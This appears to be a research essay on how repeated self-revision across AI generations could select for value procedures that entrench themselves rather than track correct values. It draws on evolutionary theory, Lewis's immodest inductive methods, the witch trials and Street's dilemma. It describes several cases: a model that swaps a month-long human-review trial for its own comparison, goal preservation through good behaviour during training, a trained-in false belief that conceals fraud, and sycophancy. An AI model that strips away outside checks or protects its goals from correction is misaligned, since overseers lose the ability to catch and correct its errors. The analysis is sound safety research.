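# Selection for self-perpetuating value procedures across generations of AI systems

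## Value procedures that can rewrite themselves

Developers of large AI systems shape a model's behaviour partly by writing a document that sets out the values the model should have, training the model on it, and testing whether the training worked. A *value procedure* underlies the document. It is the method by which a system forms, tests and revises its values, as distinct from the values it holds at a given time. AI systems have begun to help build their successors, so a model may one day inherit its value procedure from an earlier model that was free to change it.

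Suppose a company asks its current model to help prepare for training a new one. The company gives it the document of values, which ends with a short clause on who may amend it and on what evidence, along with a set of tests, and asks it to improve all of this. The current model finds that the section on honesty handles white lies badly, and rewrites it. It drops two tests that every model passes and adds a harder one. The amendment clause requires a month of trial with human reviewers. The model replaces the trial with a comparison that it runs itself, reasonably, because the reviewers disagreed with one another half the time. The new model learns from the revised package, and a year later it receives the same request and does the work under the amended clause. A *generation* is each step from a system to a successor that it helped to design, train or select, and a *lineage* is a system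 together with all its descendants.

A small version of this exists as an experiment. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six language models the tools to rewrite their own system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation starts. Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new one, opened test conversations with a copy of itself running on the draft, wrote up what it found, and then either committed the change or declared that it had finished. On committing, it left a message for its successor about what it had changed and why. In a third of the 54 runs the instruction was to create a better version of itself, and the model had to decide what "better" meant. (In the rest it had either no goal at all or the goal of making itself happier.)

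The models differed most in when they stopped. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in every run, Opus usually within three rounds. GPT-4o did so in 11% of its runs, and in one that Stroganov extended by hand, it was still elaborating at round 101. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models, although the vocabulary kept changing. Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not how the models behave under them. The experiment also falls short of the company's case because the successor was the same trained model with different instructions, and the loop of drafting, testing and committing stayed as Stroganov had built it.

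### Content, procedure, and revising the procedure

The company's request covers changes of different depths. A developer who fixes the *content* gives every later model the same list of commitments (keep promises, do not deceive users, and so on), whatever anyone learns afterwards. A developer can instead fix a *procedure* and let the content change. For example, a commitment might change whenever two thirds of a panel of reviewers vote to change it after hearing the best arguments for and against. The tenth model's commitments may then look little like the first model's, but the panel and the two-thirds rule stay the same. With a *self-revising procedure*, the panel, or whatever has since replaced it, can also vote to change the panel and the two-thirds rule. A *meta-level revision* is a change that a procedure makes to its own methods or standards. Such revision is *open-ended* when every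 part of the procedure can be revised, including the rule for making revisions.

Engineers who build self-improving software make much the same distinction. In their survey *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) call the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes to a system the "Improver". They point out that a process can produce better and better agents while its Improver gets no better at improving them. Adding a second mechanism to improve the Improver doesn't solve the problem, because something then has to improve the second mechanism. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid this regress by putting everything in one editable program. One part solves tasks, and another part rewrites the program, including itself. In their runs, the programs gave themselves persistent memory and performance tracking. When Zhang and colleagues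 moved programs that had developed on paper review and robotics to grading olympiad-level mathematics, the rewriting part accounted for nearly all of the benefit that carried over. So a change in how a system modifies itself can pass to later generations and be useful on tasks other than those where it arose.

Even that program could not edit the tests or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing which programs would produce the next ones. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) sets a different boundary. A model rewrites the text of its own improvement method, and a fixed gate rejects any new text that contains an instruction to weaken a check or that mentions the held-out tests. Both systems concern skill at tasks, but a company that let a model amend its value document would also have to decide what the model could not change.

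The case for letting a value procedure revise itself starts from error. Earlier generations were confident in values that their descendants reject, such as the acceptance of slavery, and today's values probably include a serious mistake too. A model that kept those values permanently would keep their mistakes. This argument supports only a procedure that can correct values, but procedures can also be flawed. For most of its history, the British Parliament could repeal any law, yet only men elected it, and ordinary lawmaking under that arrangement could not have made up for the exclusion of women. The remedy was to change the procedure, which Parliament did in 1918 by giving the vote to many women over thirty. A flawed procedure that cannot change will keep producing the same kind of error, and its designers cannot exempt only the sound parts from revision because they do not know which parts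 those are.

The drawback of an open-ended procedure is that every part of it can change. In an earlier research agenda on AI systems that improve other AI systems, Quintin Pope distinguishes "first-order values", a model's ability to satisfy people's preferences in a single exchange, from "second-order values", its ability to stay in line with those preferences over many rounds of interaction and learning. Training mostly rewards first-order values and gives little feedback on second-order values. An open-ended procedure depends entirely on second-order values, because it leaves no fixed text to return to.

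### The claim

The central claim about such procedures is that repeated revision selects for those that survive it, whether or not they are right. At each round, a system keeps, alters or replaces its value procedure, and after many rounds the procedures still in use are the ones whose features helped them survive. Some may survive because they *track value*: they tend to reach correct value judgements because those judgements are correct, and to correct wrong ones because they are wrong. Others may survive for reasons unconnected with correctness, such as scoring well by their own standards or making amendment difficult. If selection is strong and being right does little to help a procedure survive, the procedures that last will be those best at keeping and spreading themselves, even if neither the developers nor the AI systems intend this.

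Two versions of the amendment clause in the company's document illustrate the filter. The first lets outside reviewers replace the clause whenever they find something they prefer, which they do in about one round out of five. The second requires the current model's consent and changes in one round out of fifty. If a hundred lineages start with each version, after ten rounds about eleven of the first hundred still have their original clause, compared with about eighty-two of the second. The consent clause is then far more common than the first, but that doesn't show whether it is better or worse. The reviewers may have improved the clause every time they replaced it, or they may have been fickle, and a clause can go fifty rounds without amendment because it is excellent.

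Stroganov's runs show a mild case of content affecting survival. In that set-up, a prompt persists once the model stops revising it. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped early, saying that further changes without evidence of a problem would be "dishonest". That may have been good judgement, but a commitment to honesty gave the model a reason to leave the text alone, and that reason would have applied equally to a text with an undiscovered fault.

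The idea predates these experiments. A post on the forum LessWrong gave an early version of it, in which training leaves an AI system with a thousand separate drives, one of which happens to match human interests exactly. Training also inclines the system to build tools and to think about its own thinking, because those habits help with almost any task, and it eventually builds a successor. The successor has a somewhat different thousand drives and builds a successor of its own. This continues until the only properties left are those that every self-modification and every new successor has preserved. The post's author doubts that care for humans would be among them, because each successor would have a slightly different concept of what such care involves, and once the systems are powerful enough, nothing outside them would correct these changes. Tool-building and the pursuit of power are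 more likely to persist, since the environment keeps rewarding them in every generation.

This argument rests on plausibility, and one step in it is open to challenge. A system that cares about people has a motive to check that its successor does too, but the argument assumes that care simply erodes. According to the post, the system might notice its values changing and stop the change. But it might also approve of the change as correct moral reasoning, much as people now regard the change of mind about slavery. This makes the claim hard to dismiss, because a lineage could give the same favourable account of its history whether its values were improving or eroding.

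The post adds that a system may draw on only some of its values when it designs a successor. People who write moral philosophy and have to justify every line tend to leave out fun. A model that writes a value document for the next model could similarly leave out values that are hard to put into words.

### Variation, inheritance, selection and drift

Most of the terms biologists use for such processes also apply here. *Variation* means that the procedures in use differ. *Inheritance* means that a successor's procedure resembles that of the system that shaped it. *Selection* is a change in the mix of procedures that occurs because some leave more successors than others, and a procedure's *fitness* is the number of successors it leaves. For AI systems, fitness depends largely on resources, because developers give computing power and users to some descendants and withhold them from others. Whoever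 or whatever makes that decision is the *evaluator*.

All of these are easy to identify in the system that Zhang and colleagues built. It keeps an archive that starts with a single program. Programs from the archive write modified versions of themselves, which gives variation, and each version keeps the code its parent left unchanged, which gives inheritance. The evaluator is a fixed set of tests and a fixed rule for picking parents. A program's chance of becoming a parent rises with its test score. It falls with the number of working offspring the program already has, which keeps one successful family from crowding out the rest.

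Inheritance between AI systems can also happen through training data, where it is harder to see. Pope describes a model that filters its successor's training texts, removing whatever it rates as factually implausible. Suppose the model is slightly prejudiced against some group of people. It will then keep hostile texts about the group slightly more often and favourable ones slightly less often. The next model learns from this skewed collection, becomes more prejudiced than the first, and filters with a stronger bias. The prejudice grows because it influences what the next generation trains on, even if everyone involved wants accurate data. The same applies to any mild preference, such as one for a particular prose style.

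*Drift* is change across generations that no systematic advantage explains. A model happens to phrase a clause one way rather than another, or an odd batch of test questions favours the weaker of two drafts, and later generations inherit the result. When there are only a few lineages, such accidents can have a large effect. Writers on AI safety often use the word more loosely. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal hypothesise that an AI system that starts out aligned, meaning that it has the aims its developers intended, will generally lose that alignment after enough successive modifications, even if the modifications select for alignment by fixed and unreliable measures. They do not think this always holds. A biologist would count much of this loss of alignment as selection, because a modification that does well on a faulty measure has a systematic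 advantage. Drift sends separate lineages in different directions, whereas selection on a faulty measure pushes them all the same way. A larger sample of test questions reduces drift, but if the questions share the same faults, it makes the effect of selection more reliable.

AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August and collaborated on more than 90%, with no measured part fully autonomous, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share that Claude led had been under 1% in February, and Claude models did the rating, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). People still make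 many of an evaluator's decisions. In a safety research project described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude agents designed every experiment, but humans chose the problem and wrote the rubric that scored the results. The company in the opening example would do something similar if it let its model rewrite the document but kept control of the tests.

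## Persisting and tracking value as separate properties

The amendment clause in the company's value document could last for fifty rounds on its merits or for other reasons. *Self-perpetuation* is a procedure's tendency to persist into later generations because of its own features, whether or not it tracks value. It can arise in at least five ways.

### Five ways for a procedure to keep itself going

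The simplest is *resistance to revision*. The clause might require unanimous consent from reviewers who never agree, or require every successor to copy it word for word. The extreme case is a *locked procedure*, which passes on only exact copies of itself. Resistance can be good, as when Germany's constitution forbids amendments affecting human dignity or the democratic form of the state. Its drafters had lived through the collapse of the Weimar Republic and had good reason to include the ban.

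*Self-endorsement* means that a procedure rates at least as high as its rivals when judged by its own standards. If the company's procedure gives heavy weight to decisive answers, a review that uses it to compare procedures will mark down any rival that often leaves hard cases open, even where leaving them open was right.

A procedure can also spread by *displacing rivals*. Suppose two teams at the company maintain separate value documents, and one team's procedure takes an afternoon while the other's takes a month of trials. With a deadline coming, both teams will probably end up using the quick one. If the quick procedure also produces fluent written justifications, these may persuade people on the other team to switch even if they have never compared the two procedures on actual cases.

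A procedure produces *self-made evidence* when its use generates the findings that seem to confirm it. For example, a model advises millions of people on difficult choices, and every year the company asks them whether the model's values are sound. Approval rises, and better advice may account for some of the increase, but the people answering have also spent a year learning to judge as the model does.

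Finally, a procedure can last through *favour with the evaluator*, by producing judgements that please whoever allocates resources. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), AI systems have evolved under selective pressure from users' demands, and machine learning has automated much of the selection, since training adjusts a model in response to feedback without waiting for the market to weed out poor products. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives an example from earlier research on flattery by language models. When asked to comment on an argument, a model calls it strong if the user says they really like it and unconvincing if the user says they dislike it. DeepMind suggests that human raters may have more often rewarded answers that matched their own views during training, so that the model's estimate of the user's opinion came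 to influence its assessment of the argument.

### Persistence without a wish to persist

AI safety researchers have paid much attention to systems that might deliberately protect their goals, for instance by behaving well during training so that developers see nothing to change. Such a system could use any of the five routes, but the routes can also work without one. For example, the amendment clause that requires unanimous consent will survive even if every model that ever worked under it would have accepted its removal. A system may also be strongly motivated to preserve its goals but lack the ability to do so.

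*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a case where training could select for a convenient false belief without the system planning to deceive anyone. An AI system trades on the stock market, and training rewards it for making money and penalises it when it is caught trading on inside information. This may favour a system that "honestly believes" its trades were legitimate, perhaps because it has forgotten the fraudulent step. An investigator who searched the system's reasoning for an intention to deceive would find nothing, and the system would sincerely deny wrongdoing. The belief would survive training because systems that held it earned more reward.

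*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* holds that present AI systems have acquired preferences but no inherent values, because nothing has selected them for their own survival and growth in the way that natural selection shaped animals. If this is right, it is a reason to doubt that such systems will strive to preserve themselves. But it gives little reason to think that their value procedures are free from selection, since the paper also holds that users' demands have been selecting among AI systems all along.

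### Why self-endorsement cannot be the test

A procedure can rate itself above its rivals without being better than they are, though the rating is easily mistaken for a sign of quality. David Lewis's *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971) examines how much such a rating shows in the case of inductive methods, which are systematic ways of letting evidence determine how strongly to believe a hypothesis. Anyone choosing among these methods would want the most accurate one, but estimating accuracy already requires an inductive method, and different methods give different estimates. Lewis compares the chooser to a shopper deciding which consumer magazine to trust when each magazine publishes its own ranking of consumer magazines.

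One method *recommends* another if, by the first method's estimates, no competitor is more accurate than the second. A method is *immodest* if it recommends itself. Immodesty is thus self-endorsement in matters of belief, and Lewis argues that an adequate method must have it. Suppose someone trusts a method that is not immodest. By that method's own estimates, some competitor is more accurate. Trusting the method means accepting those estimates, so anyone who trusts it and cares about accuracy should switch to the competitor. If the competitor is not immodest either, they should switch again. The switching stops only when they reach an immodest method, so stable trust requires immodesty.

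Elga (2010), in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*, defends the same kind of consistency with an imaginary complaint. A reader objects that *Consumer Reports* has ranked itself the best consumer magazine for twenty-eight years running, seemingly exempting itself from its otherwise rigorous standards. The editors reply that when they recommend a toaster, they present the recommendation as a good one, and they cannot consistently do that while holding that another magazine's contrary recommendations are better.

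The requirement is weaker than it may sound. Littlejohn (2019), in *Should we be dogmatically conciliatory?*, considers the policy of suspending judgement whenever an equally competent person disagrees. Elga had argued that this policy is incoherent because, when the disagreement is about the policy itself, it requires its followers to suspend judgement about it too. Littlejohn answers that people can keep suspending judgement in disputes while holding no opinion on whether they are right to do so, because the two instructions never conflict. A company could likewise keep using a value procedure while unsure that it is the best available. On Lewis's argument, the company would have to stop fully trusting the procedure only if the procedure itself rated a particular rival higher.

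Immodesty may be necessary, but it is far from sufficient. Lewis remarks that "immodesty is too easy to come by" and borrows an example from the philosopher S. F. Barker, in which a fortune-teller who wonders whether crystal-gazing is reliable looks into the crystal ball and sees the answer "Yes."

He then tested how much the requirement narrows the choice within a family of methods that Rudolf Carnap had described. Suppose that things come in k kinds, and that a sample of s things contains sᵢ of kind i. The probability that the next thing belongs to kind i is then

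(sᵢ + λ/k) / (s + λ)

where the number λ (lambda) measures the method's caution. The formula treats the sample as if it also contained λ imaginary things, spread evenly over the kinds. If an urn holds balls of two colours and the first ball drawn is red, a method with λ = 2 puts the chance that the next is red at (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two thirds. With λ = 0 the chance is 1, which is complete certainty on the strength of a single ball.

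Lewis measured accuracy by average squared error and found that for any given sample exactly one method in the family is immodest. When the sample is empty, or contains things of only one kind, that method is λ = 0, which goes straight to certainty. His equations also show how someone would arrive at it. With no evidence and a universe of N things, a method with caution λ recommends one with caution (N − 1)λ/(N + λ), which is always smaller. For N = 16, λ = 2 recommends about 1.67, which recommends 1.42, which recommends 1.22, and so on. Someone who keeps switching to the recommended method therefore moves towards λ = 0, which Lewis himself considered extremely unreasonable.

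Lewis blamed the measure of accuracy and kept the requirement of immodesty. Other philosophers soon replied that he had set up the estimates wrongly, and that every method in the family is immodest once the mistake is corrected. The correction removes the slide towards zero, but it makes self-endorsement even less informative, because every method, cautious or reckless, now comes out best by its own estimates.

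Two weather forecasters can show how this happens. One puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% and the other at 20%, and the penalty for a forecast is the square of its distance from the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. By the first forecaster's beliefs, a forecast of 70% has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and a forecast of 20% has one of 0.46. By the second forecaster's beliefs, the 20% forecast costs 0.16 and the 70% forecast 0.41. Each of them honestly concludes that their own forecast is better. At least one of them is badly wrong about the weather, and neither can find out by repeating the calculation. (Voting rules can have a similar property, which economists call self-stability: a rule may win a vote held under that same rule, whatever its merits.)

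A system that revises its own value procedure goes through something like Lewis's series of switches. It adopts a rival procedure whenever its current one rates the rival higher, and keeps the current one whenever that procedure rates itself highest. After many rounds, nearly all the procedures still in use will rate themselves highest, whether they are good or bad, so nobody can tell the good ones from the bad by their ratings.

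### The witch trials as a source of their own evidence

Self-made evidence is harder to recognise, because it seems to come from outside the procedure. Hofhuis and Boudry (2019), in *‘Viral’ Hunts?*, analyse a historical case in which people died because of it. Between 1430 and 1750, Europeans put tens of thousands of people to death for diabolical witchcraft. Over that period, several older fears merged into the belief that witches made a pact with the Devil and flew from far away to secret night-time gatherings called sabbats. Because all this supposedly happened in secret, courts treated witchcraft as an exceptional crime, exempt from the normal limits on torture.

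Together, these beliefs and the use of torture formed a procedure that could run for a long time without any witches. After a hailstorm or the death of some cattle, villagers accused a neighbour with a reputation for magic. Under torture the neighbour confessed, which seemed to confirm that witches were at work. Because witches were thought to meet at sabbats, the interrogators assumed the neighbour had seen others there and demanded their names. Because witches were also thought to fly, the names could include people in distant towns. Each of those people was interrogated in the same way, and the hunt kept growing as long as each interrogation led, on average, to more than one further arrest.

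The confessions were worthless as evidence. If torture makes 95 out of 100 guilty suspects confess, and 95 out of 100 innocent ones, a confession doesn't change the odds of guilt. But the court counts each confession as proof, so it becomes more confident with every trial, and its confidence would rise at the same rate if there were no witches.

Around 1590, witch trials got out of control in and near the German city of Trier. Inquisitors in earlier trials had usually been content with up to 20 names from a suspect, but here one suspect named 60. The courts burned hundreds of people, including Dietrich Flade, the president of the university, who had supervised witch trials himself. News sheets and sermons spread the story across Germany, and a bishop who had taken part wrote a manual on how to prosecute witches. Large sabbats, child witnesses and low standards of proof, which had been peculiar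 to the region, became a model for later mass trials in Bamberg, Würzburg and elsewhere. In Holland, where people who believed in sabbats at all pictured something like a modest local dance, a persecution seldom went beyond a few executions. Hofhuis and Boudry conclude that the versions of the belief that happened to produce big trials spread furthest because they got the most attention, much as memes do in the theory they set out to defend.

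They also argue that nobody designed the arrangement and that hardly anyone gained from it. The property of executed witches rarely reached the persecutors, trials were expensive, and the episode broke Trier's social bonds. The records show people who were sincerely afraid. Heinrich Kramer wrote the *Hammer of Witches* in 1487 to promote witch-hunting, but even he barely mentioned the sabbat, the idea that later did most to spread the hunts. A long lull in witch-hunting followed his book.

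This account rests on well-documented cases, with no statistical comparison across regions, and Holland differed from Trier in many ways besides its beliefs about the sabbat. The claim that certain beliefs spread *because* they enlarged the trials is therefore less certain than the description of how a single trial sustained itself. That description is enough to show that a procedure can produce confirming evidence for generations while giving wrong answers about nearly everything it is used to investigate.

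### What there is to track

The judges in Trier were wrong about a matter of fact. It is less obvious what a value procedure could be wrong about, and philosophers give different answers, which change what "tracking value" means.

*Moral realism*, as Horn describes it in *Evolution and the Epistemological Challenge to Moral Realism*, holds that there are truths about value that depend neither on people's actual attitudes nor on the attitudes they would have after ideal reflection. On this view, slavery was wrong when almost everyone accepted it, and would have been wrong even if everyone still accepted it after thinking as carefully as possible. A procedure tracks value if it tends to arrive at such truths because they are true.

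Other philosophers take value to be whatever ideal reflection would endorse. On Peter Railton's account of a person's own good, for example, something is good for you, roughly, if you would want yourself to want it if you had full information. In this sense, a procedure tracks value if it moves judgements towards the ones that would survive such reflection. On a third view, value depends on the procedure itself, and a judgement is correct if the procedure in use, properly followed, leads to it.

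### Street's dilemma and a realist reply

Realists about value face a problem that closely resembles the one about AI lineages. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, starts from the premise that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. People nearly everywhere think that the survival of their children matters and that they should return favours. Ancestors with such inclinations left more descendants, while a creature that saw danger to its life as a reason to go ahead would soon have died. Selection shaped our considered judgements indirectly, by acting on the basic inclinations they grew out of, which are of a kind we share with other animals. If we had evolved more like lions, among which males often kill offspring that are not their own, our considered judgements about infanticide would probably be different. Street makes the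 argument conditional on this evolutionary account being roughly right.

The dilemma concerns how this influence relates to the independent truths that realists believe in. If there is no relation, relying on our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting wind and tide steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by an extraordinary coincidence. In Street's view, reflection does not help, because people can assess a value judgement only by using other value judgements, and if selection distorted all of them, the ones used for checking are distorted too.

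If there is a relation, realists have to explain it, and the obvious explanation is that perceiving moral truths helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Street finds this a poor scientific hypothesis. Noticing a fire or a predator clearly helps an animal, but it is much harder to see how perceiving a moral truth would. A simpler explanation is that certain judgements led our ancestors to behave in ways that left more children, whether or not the judgements were true. Parents who thought they should care for their offspring did so, and more of the offspring lived. This also explains the widespread tendency to favour one's own group over outsiders. Many people now believe this tendency is a mistake, and an ability to perceive moral truth would be unlikely to produce it.

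Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, replies on the realists' behalf by considering two cases. In the first, pleasure is usually good for the person who has it, and pain usually bad. Evolution got our ancestors to pursue nourishing food, their children's welfare and standing in the group by making these things pleasant, and people came to value what they enjoyed. If pleasure is good, making something pleasant also makes it good, so the same process produced both the belief and the fact that makes it true, without anyone having to perceive that fact. Skarsaune calls this a pre-established harmony, a phrase he takes from Enoch, whose *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010) offers a similar evolutionary explanation. In the second case, pleasure is not usually good. Most of our value judgements are then probably false, but any realist would have to accept that with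 or without evolution, so Skarsaune doesn't consider it a problem for realism.

Street had tried to block this reply by arguing that pain is bad only because creatures in pain are disposed to treat it as bad, so its badness depends on their attitudes. Skarsaune answers that realists such as Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit claimed only that value is independent of beliefs and judgements, not of raw responses like these. He also grants that the harmony covers just one of the ways evolution shaped our values, though he thinks it is the strongest. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts, arguing that the three main objections to it fail. The debate remains unsettled, and Koon's *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking* (2024) is one of the more recent contributions.

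Street notes that the dilemma applies to any cause of our value judgements, not just a biological one, if the cause has extensive influence and the best explanation of how it works doesn't involve moral truth. Selection among AI value procedures could meet both conditions. The second condition is easier to investigate for AI systems than for humans, because there are records of what the evaluator rewarded and sometimes of why. If reviewers kept a procedure because they judged its answers correct, moral truth may have influenced the selection through them, to the extent that their judgement is sound.

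For a harmony like Skarsaune's to hold in AI, selection would need to favour something that also tends to make its products good. User satisfaction is a candidate, because if what satisfies people is usually good for them, selection for pleasing users would push procedures towards good judgements even if no model understood why they were good. The model that praised whatever argument the user liked is a counterexample to any strong version of this claim, since it pleased the user by judging badly. So even if Skarsaune is right about human evolution, someone would have to show separately that the link holds for what evaluators reward in AI systems.

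### When the standard moves with the procedure

If value is what ideal reflection would endorse, persisting and tracking value are still different properties. A person who favours their own group over outsiders can be mistaken on this view, because the attitude might not survive reflection alongside the rest of what they believe. A locked procedure can stop a lineage well short of what reflection would support, and evidence the lineage produces itself can corrupt the information that reflection needs. But what reflection would endorse depends on attitudes, and revision can change those. Street imagines someone called Ann, whose good includes a long life because she would want one if fully informed. If her attitudes change so much that she would no longer want one even if fully informed, a long life is no longer part of her good. A lineage of AI systems might similarly change its attitudes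 in ways that make reflection endorse the values it already has.

A developer could prevent that by defining the target as what present-day people would endorse after ideal reflection, which gives a fixed standard for measuring later models. Street observes that another community can use its own attitudes to fix the meaning of "good" in the same way, and then nothing independent of both definitions settles whose meaning is better. However, the definition may be all the developer needs to judge whether a lineage has remained faithful to the people who started it.

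If value depends on the procedure itself, the distinction between persisting and tracking value seems to disappear. When the procedure in use determines what is valuable, a procedure that survives by blocking every rival is right about value for as long as it survives. Selection then could not favor procedures that persist without tracking value, because there could be no such procedures.

One reply is that a procedure can still fail by standards accepted when it began. In the company's case, the month's trial let somebody else catch the model's mistakes, until the model replaced it with its own comparison. Nothing is wrong under the current clause, but the lineage has lost an outside check that the company and the first model both treated as essential to a sound procedure. The witch trials are an even clearer case. The judges wanted to punish people who had harmed their neighbours by magic,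 and they burned people who had not. That was a failure by the judges' own standards, not just modern ones, and people writing in the city's records a few decades later expressed anguish about it.

The reply has limits. The starting point may have accepted both the rule for making changes and the standards that those changes later removed, in which case the outcome follows the rule but violates the standards. Departing from the original standards may also be an improvement, as the rejection of slavery was. And if the starting point contained few standards, later versions have little to violate. The reply does establish that a lineage can go wrong in a way that doesn't depend on realism, by making factual errors about its own aims or by dropping a safeguard for reasons that the earlier version would have rejected.

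The view that only the current procedure counts, and that earlier standards have no authority, is consistent but undermines the case for revision. The reason for letting a procedure amend itself was that it might contain mistakes, and on this view no procedure in use ever does.

### The argument in numbered premises

With persistence and tracking held apart, the central claim can be set out as an argument:

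1. AI systems differ in their value procedures, and so do successive versions of one system.
2. A successor's procedure resembles that of the system that helped to design, train or select it.
3. Some procedures leave more successors than others because of their own features.
4. The features that help a procedure to persist go together only imperfectly with tracking value.
5. No force inside or outside the lineages corrects the resulting errors fast enough to make up for this.

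Therefore, over many generations, the procedures in use will tend to be the ones best at persisting, and they will often track value less well than the rivals they replaced.

If the first three premises are true, selection takes place. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) matches them to ordinary practice in AI development: models inherit from earlier ones when developers reuse parameters or data; they vary because the data mix and training objectives change; and some are more likely than others to have successors because benchmark results influence funding and deployment. The paper applies the premises to models in general, which leaves open whether they also hold for the models' value procedures. The words "because of their own features" in the third premise rule out drift.

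The fourth premise is weaker than it looks, because it allows that tracking value helps a procedure survive. Suppose there are 1,000 procedures, of which 100 track value well and have a 95% chance of surviving each round. Of the 900 that track it badly, 880 have an 80% chance and 20 are almost locked, with a 99.9% chance. On average, the good trackers are much more likely to survive a round than the bad ones. But after 100 rounds, if no new procedures are added, the expected number of good trackers still in use is less than one, while about 18 of the almost locked procedures remain. A positive correlation between tracking value and surviving therefore doesn't guarantee that the procedures that last will track value well. A covariance formula from evolutionary theory gives the general relationship between a trait and survival.

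Doing good can even shorten a technology's life. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model people who meet at random and either cooperate or exploit each other, with an AI agent acting for each of them. Some people are selfish, and others cooperate if they expect the same in return. A "moral" agent can only cooperate, and the other side can see which kind of agent it faces. This lets cooperative people trust one another when they otherwise would not, but it also shows selfish people whom they can safely exploit. The selfish earn more and become more common, until nobody is left who wants the moral agent. If people may refuse to deal with anyone whose agent is unconstrained, however, there is an equilibrium in which both types adopt the moral agent and earn the same. The model is about how human preferences evolve, so it bears on value procedures only by analogy,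 but it shows precisely how a good effect can remove its own support.

The fifth premise is about how strong correction has to be. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) derives a condition for the case where serving humans reduces an AI system's capacity to replicate. Selection favours full alignment if rB is at least as large as c, where c is that reduction, B is the reward people give, and r is how strongly the rewards favour aligned systems over self-directed ones. For example, if c is 2 and B is 5, r has to be at least 0.4. If people cannot tell the two kinds of system apart, r is zero and larger rewards do not help. Below the threshold, aligned systems become less common in normal generations, though they can partly recover after a disaster if people restore them first.

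Correction can also come too late. The scale of the German witch-hunts eventually provoked resistance, and critics challenged the legal procedures. The persecutions became milder from the 1630s, some forty years after the hunts in and around Trier.

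## Whether successive AI systems undergo selection

The argument's first three premises, on variation, inheritance and unequal persistence, adapt a test that the geneticist Richard Lewontin published in 1970. Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, set out his three conditions for evolution by natural selection:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
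2. Individuals of different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

In 1985 Lewontin restated the conditions more abstractly, as variation, differential fitness and heredity. In that form they can apply to languages, companies or value procedures. They are also weak conditions, because a population can meet all three and still evolve very differently from animals.

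In 2009 the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith added a set of scales to this yes-or-no test. They include how faithfully offspring copy their parents, how smooth the effects of traits are (whether a small change in a trait makes only a small difference to success), and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Populations that score well on most scales are *paradigmatic* cases of Darwinian evolution, and the rest are more or less *marginal*. Empires are marginal because they grow at different rates but have no clear births. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they copy themselves without mutating.

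Value procedures probably score low on smoothness, because a small change to one can have large effects. In the company's case, the model replaced the month-long trial with a comparison that it ran itself. This changed only one clause but affected every later amendment.

### Rival developers and rival candidates

Suppose a dozen companies sell competing models, each with its own value document and its own way of amending it. These procedures vary, and later models loosely inherit them. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that even a model trained from scratch resembles earlier ones, because developers reuse architectures, datasets and training environments. Companies also borrow from their rivals, so a model can inherit features from several companies' models. Boudry and Friederich think this weakens natural selection among AI systems. But borrowing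 also passes on value procedures. If four rivals adopt a company's amendment clause, the clause survives even if the company goes bankrupt.

Unequal persistence is the doubtful condition here. A company may win customers because it has more chips or because its model writes better code. Its value procedure then spreads too, but a quite different procedure would have spread just as far. In that case selection acts on companies but not on their value procedures. Selection acts on the procedures only if they affect the company's success, for example if not waiting for a trial with reviewers lets the company release models a month sooner.

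Selection is clearer when a single developer chooses among candidates. Suppose a developer trains twenty models from the same predecessor, tests them and builds on one. The candidates vary less than rival companies' models do, but inheritance is close and persistence is highly unequal, since only one candidate has successors. All twenty had the same chips and staff behind them, so the outcome depends mostly on their own features and on luck in the tests. Their value procedures undergo selection only if those procedures affect the test results, either directly or through something they influence, such as how often a model refuses requests.

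### One system with no rivals

Lewontin's conditions describe a population, so a system that edits itself and has no rivals is harder to classify. The evolutionary biologist Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, uses the phrase "persistence without descent" for AI systems that last and change but do not reproduce, and thinks it broadly fits today's large language models. Developers retrain and update these models, and improvements carry over, so changes accumulate within a lineage. Rainey compares this to Lamarck's idea that organisms pass on what they acquire during their lives, and does not count it as Darwinian. Hendrycks would accept it as inheritance, since he requires only that later versions resemble earlier ones, but a lone system still has no competitor to outnumber.

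Two processes can still filter a self-revising AI system's value procedures. One is selection among candidate revisions. For example, the system might draft five versions of its amendment clause and keep the one it judges best. During the comparison, the drafts form a small population in which only one leaves a successor. Many repetitions can produce an elaborate procedure, because each round starts from the last winner. This selection can explain why the lineage moved towards whatever the standard for judging drafts favoured, but not why the result would be good by any other standard. The system judges the drafts by the procedure currently in force, so the standard changes as the system revises that procedure.

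The other process is mere persistence, which requires no comparison. Suppose a single lineage alternates between the two amendment clauses from the earlier example. The easy clause changes in one round out of five and the hard one in one out of fifty, so they last about five and fifty rounds at a time, respectively. Over a long history, the lineage spends 50/55 of its time, or 91%, under the hard clause, without anyone having to prefer it. Anyone who inspects the system at a random moment will therefore probably find the hard clause.

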